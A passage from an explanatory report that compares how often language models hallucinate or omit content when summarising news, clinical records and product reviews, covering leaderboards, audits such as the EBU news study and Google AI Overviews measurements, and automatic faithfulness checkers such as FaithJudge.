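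The rates were higher in November than in August because the articles were harder. The models hadn't got worse, since Vectara retested many of the same ones. The figures aren't a good estimate for the best models of December 2026, because all the leading companies have released newer ones. But they show that an operator can infer little about a model's error rate on long, difficult articles from a rate below 1% on short, easy ones.

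They also show that a more capable model isn't always more faithful. Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* had already reported this on the old articles, where DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, much higher than its non-reasoning predecessor. One possible reason is that a model trained to work things out will put its own conclusions in the summary, even when the prompt forbids inference. Some of those conclusions may be correct, but they would still misinform a reader about what the article said.

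The measured rate also depends on the scorer. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from another leaderboard, which includes tasks other than summarising and uses a language model, guided by human-labelled examples, to judge the output. Among the selected models, rates ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Anyone who quotes a model's "hallucination rate" therefore needs to state the articles, task and scorer used to measure it.

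### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Vectara counts whole summaries, but many studies count sentences or atomic claims, which gives much lower figures for the same output. If each claim is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, then the probability that a summary of n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim in a summary independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary of 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). Even with this low error rate per claim, about one reader in four would receive a summary with an error.

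| Claims in the summary | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% of claims wrong | 5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

By the same formula, no more than about one claim in 3,000 can be wrong if at most 1% of 30-claim summaries are to contain an error. A model with the same error rate on every claim is much more likely to get a short message about a wrist entirely right than a discharge summary.

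Errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands one paragraph may get several claims wrong at once. At an error rate of 1% per claim, a 30-claim summary contains 0.3 errors on average. If errors were independent, 26% of summaries would contain at least one. If errors always came in threes, 10% would. The share would fall to 1% if every claim in a faulty summary were wrong, and rise to 30% if no summary had more than one error. The same rate per claim can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 30% of readers receive an error, so an operator has to count faulty summaries directly.

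A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher error rate per document. *Faithful by Design* (Robert Williams, 2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The clinicians classed 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning that the error could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain a hallucination and about 6% would contain a major one.

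### Human and model summaries compared

A standard of "about as good as a person" requires measuring people too. Several early comparisons favoured the models. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people preferred the models' summaries to human ones, leading Pu and colleagues, who ran it, to conclude that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Other studies found fewer hallucinations in the models' summaries than in people's.

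Liu and colleagues' own results, published in June 2026, favour the human writers. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese fiction, scientific papers, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks and EU legal texts in 24 languages. For each source, three crowd workers ranked the six summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

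Depending on the model, the workers ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time. They also rated each summary from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human ones on coherence. This may explain the earlier results, because a reader who gives only one overall preference can reward smooth writing without noticing that something is missing.

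The five models, used as judges, also chose the human summaries between 70% and 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries, since models tend to favour text that resembles their own. When they had people write new summaries that the models could not have seen in training, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

The comparison of human and model errors depends partly on whether outside sources count as support, but counting only the source doesn't reverse the overall result. Four automatic methods split the summaries into atomic claims and checked them against outside sources, and human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When only the source counted, human summaries scored below the models' average only on the science news, where the task included explaining terms. On the other four datasets, the instructions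 forbade outside information, and human summaries did not score below the models' average by either standard.

This evidence weakens the claim that models summarise better than people more than it weakens the fourth view. Some of the human writers were professionals or experts in the subject, and a nurse at the end of a shift may not write as well. The ratings don't show how many summaries contained an error, and none of the sources was a clinical note or a conversation. With a human win rate of 66%, the model's summary still ranked higher about a third of the time. The model is probably worse than a specialist writer, but many readers don't have a specialist to write for them.

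The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources. A longer summary usually makes more claims, so it can contain more errors even if each claim is equally reliable.

### Conclusions that go too far

Overgeneralisation is a harder problem for the fourth view, because here the models did much worse than experts on the same task. In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'. These are odds, not rates, so if the experts had overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries, the models would have done so in about 35%. Some broad conclusions are harmless, but a doctor could give a drug to a 75-year-old because a summary left out that the trial enrolled only younger adults.

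A count of fabrications can easily miss this error, because the summary names the right drug, disease and result. Robert Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. He told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. An annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for statistical claims but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that went beyond the trial's data.

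For the average on this scale to be 1.55, at least 23 of the 51 summaries (45%) must have received the lowest score. The same paper also cites a hallucination rate of 1.47%. That rate comes from a different task and counts sentences rather than summaries, and the 45% depends on a single annotator's judgement of what counts as overstatement. Even so, someone who had read only the lower figure would badly underestimate how often these models overstate a trial's findings.

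The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found a related fault when it questioned leading chatbots. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several models gave a single answer as if it applied to the whole UK. A reader in Scotland could therefore act on an accurate account of the English rule.

An operator can measure overgeneralisation like any other error, but only if it decides in advance to look for it. A prompt may not prevent it, since Peters and Chin-Yee's warnings against inaccuracy backfired.

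### Getting the same message right every time

Most leaderboards run each model once on each item. A single run gives a fair estimate of how many readers will receive an error, because most readers see only one summary of a given source. It doesn't show whether a model that got an item right will get it right again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five succeeded at least once on every family, which suggests that they were able to answer the questions, but not reliably.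 For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so its error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are more relevant to an intermediary that reads photographs of letters than to one that receives typed text.

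Two models with the same average error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose that, on a set of 100 messages, Model A always fails on the same 3, while Model B has a 3% chance of failing on each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 97% | 97% |
| Correct on all of four tries | 97% | 89% |
| Correct on at least one of four tries | 97% | Over 99.99% |

A leaderboard that runs each item once can't distinguish Model A from Model B, but a clinic would want to know which it had. If Model A handles the clinic's standard wrist message correctly in testing, it will always do so, and staff can look for the few messages it can't handle. A successful test of Model B is much weaker evidence, because the model could get the same message wrong the next day. Repeating the request and comparing the answers would catch most of Model B's errors but none of Model A's. Real models presumably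 fall between the two.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that score similarly in a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's scores overlapped after the first run. With repeated runs, Astra solved all 25 problems of one type every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time in three runs. The researchers also retested two differences they had found between older and newer versions of models, and only one appeared again.

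Full Fact asked its questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and only a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent. In one, a model that had been giving a coherent answer abandoned it altogether. A person who had checked that chatbot once and found it correct would have had no warning that its answer would change.

### What a measured rate means for the next message

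Suppose a clinic checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 300 summaries without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After n checks without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free checks.

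This is a guarantee in the strict sense, but like a conformal filter's guarantee, it depends on future messages being similar to the ones measured and on the labels being correct. Measuring only shows how good the output already is and doesn't change it to meet a target, as a filter does.

The average error rate is the best estimate of the chance of an error in a message when people know nothing else about it. But they usually do know more, for example that a letter is long, comes from the cancer department or contains shorthand, and then the relevant rate is the one for letters of that kind.

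The clinic could measure each kind separately, but the sample may contain too few examples of some kinds. If only 6 of the 300 checked summaries came from the cancer department, and all 6 were correct, the department's true error rate could still be as high as 39% at the same level of confidence. A random sample also contains few rare and complicated messages, where mistakes often do the most harm. Deliberately checking more of these messages would help, but it takes time from the staff who know enough to judge them.

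An average also gives every error the same weight. A model that adds a harmless definition to 2% of its summaries has a higher error rate than one that omits the follow-up scan from 1%, but most patients would be safer with the first. The clinic therefore needs to count harmful errors separately, and because these are rarer, it needs a larger sample to estimate their rate.

Finally, the clinic has to measure its error rate again whenever it changes its model or prompt, just as it would have to replace a calibration set. A company that switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 would have raised its hallucination rate on Vectara's articles from 3.3% to 13.6%.

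## Whether error rates in tests hold in products people use

When Vectara tests a model, it supplies an article and asks for a summary. A news assistant also has to find the articles and notice which are out of date, and a hospital's summary tool has to select from hundreds of notes. Leaderboards such as Vectara's don't measure the errors that these extra steps introduce. Audits of products do, and they report failure rates from about 3% to over 60%. But the auditors counted different kinds of failure, and some of the best-known figures aren't hallucination rates.

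### What European broadcasters found

The most widely quoted audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added questions about local news. In all, 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

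The journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). These figures overlap because one answer can have several problems. Sourcing and accuracy alone add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both.

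The 45% is not a hallucination rate, mainly because it counts answers that gave no links as sourcing problems. The results for each assistant show how much this affects the figure. The accuracy column leaves out errors in direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
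| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest significant factual errors. In 42% of its answers, it didn't link to any specific page. It also often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster's work. The EBU suspects it did this because it had been asked to use the broadcaster's reporting. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

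The accuracy figure isn't a hallucination rate either, since an assistant can give a wrong answer by faithfully repeating an outdated source. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

The answers that cited the participating broadcasters' own content give a better estimate of unfaithfulness. Of these, 15% misrepresented that content with a significant inaccuracy or a faulty quotation. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the quotation in the BBC article it cited was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is similar, but Perplexity's wording wasn't the leader's. A program that searched the article for the exact quotation would have caught the change.

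The 15% doesn't include most omissions, some of which appear under context instead. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, so they had some reason to judge harshly. Each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue was backed by evidence. Even so, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating newsrooms, and some of that variation probably comes from differences between the raters.

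### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers rated by the BBC itself, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237 about six months later. That drop is too large to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Most of that improvement came from Gemini, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy at all.

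The two rounds also differed in ways that could have pushed the results in either direction. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some progress. On the other hand, the organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer concerned stories that were still developing. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first round to 17 of 3,113 (about 0.5%) across all the broadcasters in the second.

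Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that in January 2026 a Polish press research organisation presented a replication with similar results. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures when it called for regulation at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

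Newer assistants did much better on a narrower test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each question asked for a detail from a BBC article published the same day, such as a figure or a place, and the chatbots could search the web. Four of the six got more than 90% right. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, but it also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4, at 95.0%, is weak evidence that it is more accurate. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

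The chatbots did worse when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. On one day's questions, the best systems scored 11% to 13% lower, and the average drop was 16% to 17%. Answering without options is closer to how people use a chatbot, though a question about one detail is still much easier than "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" A chatbot that gets 5% of questions about one detail wrong could give flawed answers to broader questions much more often.

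A third test was about resisting propaganda. For *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, on 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above search results did so less often, but still in most cases. Ordinary search results left false stories entirely unchallenged more often than chatbots did, but less often than AI summaries did.

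This test measures factuality, not faithfulness, so a chatbot could fail it by accurately summarising a Russian state news article.

### Summaries above search results

Google's AI Overviews are the most widely read summaries of this kind, with more than 2 billion users. Google generates them with a Gemini model from retrieved web pages, and has said that they generally don't hallucinate in the way other language models do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested this in March and April 2026 with 55,393 trending searches from the United States, 13.7% of which returned an overview. A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

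| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Indirect or less specific support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. (the only source giving that time was about 2025) |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (one source has 2023) |
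| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (it only loops around it) |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |

The last three rows add up to the paper's headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. A stricter reader would get 15.4% by adding the second row, since last year's finishing time doesn't support a claim about this year's. A more lenient reader might leave out the cases where sources conflict, because the overview did match one of the sources.

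The 7.0% is probably somewhat too high. Haofei Xu and colleagues didn't collect the text of social media pages or videos, so a claim supported only by a YouTube video counted as unsupported. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone received nearly 13% of the citations. The 2.7% is more reliable. In a check of 100 labels, human reviewers agreed with every label of "contradicted" or "not found". However, the step that split the overviews into claims missed about 17% of the facts in them, so the count may leave out some errors.

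The average overview contained 13 checked claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. If errors were independent, 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim, but the share would be lower if errors were clustered. The audit provides little evidence about medical questions, because only 74 of the overviews answered searches about health, while more than a third answered searches about sport.

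The sites cited in Google's summaries had higher credibility scores on average than the ordinary results on the same page, but a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. Choosing better sites would therefore not necessarily make the summaries more faithful.

Oumi, a company that builds hallucination detectors, got much worse results for the same product. In late 2025 and early 2026, it ran searches at the request of the *New York Times*, based on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. About 91% of the newer overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. 33% of individual claims were unsupported, three times the rate in the other audit.

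Much of this gap probably comes from differences in method. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared claims only with those passages and the page's title and address. If the support for a claim appeared two paragraphs further down, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, while Haofei Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. The questions also differed, as SimpleQA asks for obscure facts and the trending searches were mostly about current events. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. That is a fair criticism of the 91% as an estimate for ordinary users, but it doesn't explain why correct answers so often lacked support in the passages they cited.

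Oumi also found that a newer model can be more accurate but less faithful to its sources. Accuracy rose after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds of testing, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Readers therefore get more correct answers from the newer version but can fully check a smaller share of them against the links.

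*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes an earlier test, run in 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, in which AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time.

### Summaries of patients' records

In hospitals, the source is usually a patient's record, which can contain years of notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 study by Bodanki and colleagues of a summary tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital group. The researchers built a detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 individual claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about 7 of the 60 claims in an average summary.

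Yesil Science treats every flagged claim as fabricated, but the detector can be wrong. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims in a validation set. If the other 3% or so were all false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9% than 12%. The validation set also contained only five summaries, which may not represent the other 671. The rate also doesn't show how many flagged claims could affect a patient's care.

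The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Most of a record doesn't belong in a summary, which makes the low figure less worrying. But the tool can't mention an allergy recorded only in a note it never used, and checking its claims against the record won't reveal the omission.

The summaries also changed from one attempt to the next. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate, but a doctor who reads one may miss something that appears only in the other.

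The physicians who gave Kahl and colleagues feedback on a similar tool rarely mentioned hallucinations. The tools and hospitals were different, but the way errors were found probably explains much of the contrast, because a detector checks every claim, while busy doctors comment on what they notice and consider worth reporting.

Studies of note-writing that count omissions tend to find more omissions than hallucinations. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. These figures come from 18 experimental set-ups, so they don't describe any single product in use.

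*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared a working AI tool with physicians at drafting the part of the discharge paperwork that describes a patient's stay. The pilot covered 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors changed less of the AI drafts than of the physicians' drafts, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, because a lightly edited draft may have had few errors or its reviewers may have missed them.

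Other comparisons are more favourable. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians. They rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less of the important information. But the patient records were simulated, and real ones are often longer and less orderly. Hughes, in a 2026 article for the trade publication TechTarget, describes another study which concluded that AI summaries of hospital stays may be safe to deploy "with appropriate guardrails".

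### Product reviews

A summary can also mislead by changing the tone of its source. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study by Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, in which six models summarised product reviews and media interviews. The models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. The researchers suggest that models give too much weight to the beginning of a text. If a review praises a speaker's sound and then complains about its battery, a summary that includes only the praise misrepresents the reviewer's opinion, even if every detail in it is accurate.

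In the same study, seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

This is a large difference, but the experiment was small and the researchers chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions. They also compared the summaries with full reviews, not with summaries written by people, so some of the effect could come from shortening a review, which a human editor would do too. Participants said what they intended to do but didn't spend any money. The researchers presented the study in December 2025, so the models are at least a year old. The 26.5% is better evidence of unfaithfulness than the purchase figures, since it comes from comparing each summary with its source. The article's headline figure, a hallucination rate of 60%,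 comes from answering questions, not summarising.

### Why audits and leaderboards disagree

Much of the difference comes from retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the chatbots' errors to finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. The average error rate across the six chatbots was about 12%, so less than 4 percentage points came from anything other than retrieval. That is close to the 3.3% that Vectara measured for its best model on its newer articles, though the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks what it says, while the 12% is more relevant to someone who asks about the news.

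The sources also change after the model is trained. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that identified Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Vectara's tests can't produce this kind of error because their articles don't change after the model reads them.

When a question is open, the model also has to decide what belongs in the answer. Vectara's prompt fixes the source and the length, and its score ignores omissions, but the journalists in the EBU study could mark down an answer for missing context or an unattributed opinion. They were also more thorough than most automatic scorers, and checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the assistants' sources were hard to trace.

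Finally, human audits are slow, and the products change before the results appear. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the EBU study, but OpenAI had replaced that model as the default by the time of publication. Today's assistants probably make fewer factual errors than the 2025 figures suggest. It's less clear that they are more faithful to their sources, given what happened to Google's overviews when the model improved.

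### When errors are most frequent

Averages hide large differences between questions. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of the assistants' answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had significant issues, as did 47% of their answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU found that assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines, detailed figures, and topics where the answer depends on whose opinion is reported.

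The chatbots tested by Suzgun and colleagues were also less accurate in Hindi, answering 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote Hindi fluently but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details from the Hindi article. This is a serious weakness in an intermediary, because people who can't easily read English are among those who could benefit most from one.

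Questions that contain a mistake are even harder for chatbots. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Users make such mistakes unintentionally. A patient who misreads the clinic's message and thinks their wrist is broken might ask how long a broken wrist takes to heal. An answer about healing times would confirm the misunderstanding, even if the chatbot had the clinic's message in its context.

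Local abbreviations are a recurring problem in medicine. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool that advises clinicians in African primary care, and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation, such as expanding "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Eight more responses contradicted the clinician's note or went beyond it. One of them stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note didn't mention hydration. The remaining cases include errors of medical knowledge, such as treating an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude as abnormal, so the 3.4% doesn't measure only faithfulness.

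*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that drafts end-of-shift handover notes for Taiwanese nurses. Its language model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarising the text of radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

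## Whether automatic checkers and human readers catch the errors

Most safeguards for free text, like the nurses' check of their handover notes, depend on a person or a program noticing errors. A conformal filter needs a scorer that gives false claims low scores, and an accountable process needs a reviewer who spots mistakes. In tests, both automatic checkers and people miss a substantial share of errors, and people do worst when they don't have the source.

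### Two kinds of checker

Most automatic checkers are either entailment models or language models acting as judges. An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts, with each pair labeled by whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, software supplies the source as the first text and a claim from the summary as the second. The clinic's message about the wrist implies "not broken", contradicts "broken" and neither implies nor contradicts "sprained".

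*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models developed. An early one, SummaC, compared source sentences with summary sentences and combined the scores. A later one, AlignScore, compared larger chunks of text. MiniCheck's developers had too few human-labelled examples, so they had GPT-4 write artificial hallucinations for training. Comparing single sentences can fail for the same reason as quoting them, since a specialist may report another hospital's finding in one sentence and reject it in the next.

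A judge is a general language model given the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported content. It needs no special training, and it can quote the words it flags and give a reason. Judges usually cost more to run. HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, has only 110 million parameters in its open version, yet it outscored several much larger language models in Tamber and colleagues' tests.

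### From FaithBench to FaithJudge

In 2024, *FaithBench* showed that both kinds of checker did badly on difficult cases. The researchers took summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard. Some source passages were designed to cause errors, such as one that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The researchers ran five popular checkers on the summaries and kept the passages for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

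Two or three annotators then marked every suspicious phrase in each summary. They labelled a phrase "unwanted" if the passage contradicted it, or if it was neither supported by the passage nor true. They labelled it "benign" if it wasn't in the passage but was true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" if people could disagree about whether it was a hallucination. Each summary received the worst label given to any phrase in it.

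The researchers scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a checker flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. A coin toss would score 50%. The checkers scored between 45% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 58% (GPT-4 Turbo). These scores are low partly because the researchers chose cases on which the five checkers disagreed, so at least one checker had to be wrong. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same checkers would do on ordinary summaries, where many errors are more obvious.

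Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge. Before a judge assesses a summary, FaithJudge gives it nine other summaries of the same article as examples, with the annotators' notes on what was wrong in each. The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* was 84.0% with the examples and at most 68.8% without them. With the examples, it flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). The 84.0% excludes the benign and questionable cases, about half of which o3-mini flagged. A majority vote among several judges scored lower, at about 80%.

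FaithJudge works well for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles. A clinic can't use it on a new message, because nobody has annotated nine other summaries of that message.

Later checkers don't use such examples. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures how often a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty output worse than a randomly chosen sound one. On three standard benchmarks, the figure was roughly 76% to 89%. Replacing a general question with one written for the task raised it from 79% to 88% on one of the benchmarks.

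Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of news summaries. The models' verdicts matched the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. On the larger set, though, a checker that approved every summary would have matched 82% of the labels. Both models are small and cheap, and the researchers turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

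### What a checker does to a 5% error rate

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 summaries to send, of which 500 (5%) are faulty, and a checker holds back every summary it flags. The table shows FaithJudge's rates between those of two invented checkers, one more lenient and one better.

| Checker | Faulty, held back | Faulty, released | Sound, held back | Error rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5.0% |
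| Catches 60%, 2% false alarms | 300 | 200 | 190 | 2.1% |
| Catches 81%, 13% false alarms (FaithJudge) | 405 | 95 | 1,235 | 1.1% |
| Catches 95%, 5% false alarms | 475 | 25 | 475 | 0.3% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as Rautenberg and Schippkus's formula for the answers that a judge accepts. A checker with FaithJudge's rates would cut errors by more than three-quarters without any staff time, but it wouldn't come close to eliminating them. To get the error rate down to 0.1% with the same share of false alarms, the checker would have to catch more than 98% of faulty summaries.

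The clinic also has to deal with the 1,640 summaries that the checker held back. Three-quarters of them are sound, so staff who review them will mostly read false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as the summarising model improves. If only 0.5% of the summaries were faulty, the same checker would hold back about 1,330, of which about 40 would contain an error. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 97 of every 100 summaries may well stop reading them closely.

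The table doesn't cover omissions because these checkers don't look for them. A clinic could run an entailment model in the other direction, to check whether the summary implies each sentence of the source, but the model would flag every sentence the summary leaves out, and the large majority of source sentences don't belong in the summary.

### Whether the human labels are right

All these scores assume that the human labels are correct. The annotators for *FaithBench* were mostly specialists, and half had published research on hallucination. When they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.75 for the clear cases but was lower with borderline labels included. If specialists overlook errors when they work alone, with the source open and no other job to do, a busy reviewer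 probably will too.

Most benchmarks give each summary a single label. In theory, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule. Suppose a summary has three sentences and the second is unsupported, so the sentences score 1, 0 and 1. The rule takes the minimum, 0. An annotator who goes by overall impression comes closer to taking the mean, 0.67, and may call the summary faithful.

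Zhang and colleagues had five open language models score every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the minimum or the mean of the scores correlated better with the human labels. The mean did better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. The highest correlation was 0.47, so neither rule predicted the labels well. The models disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the comparison was still valid at those error rates.

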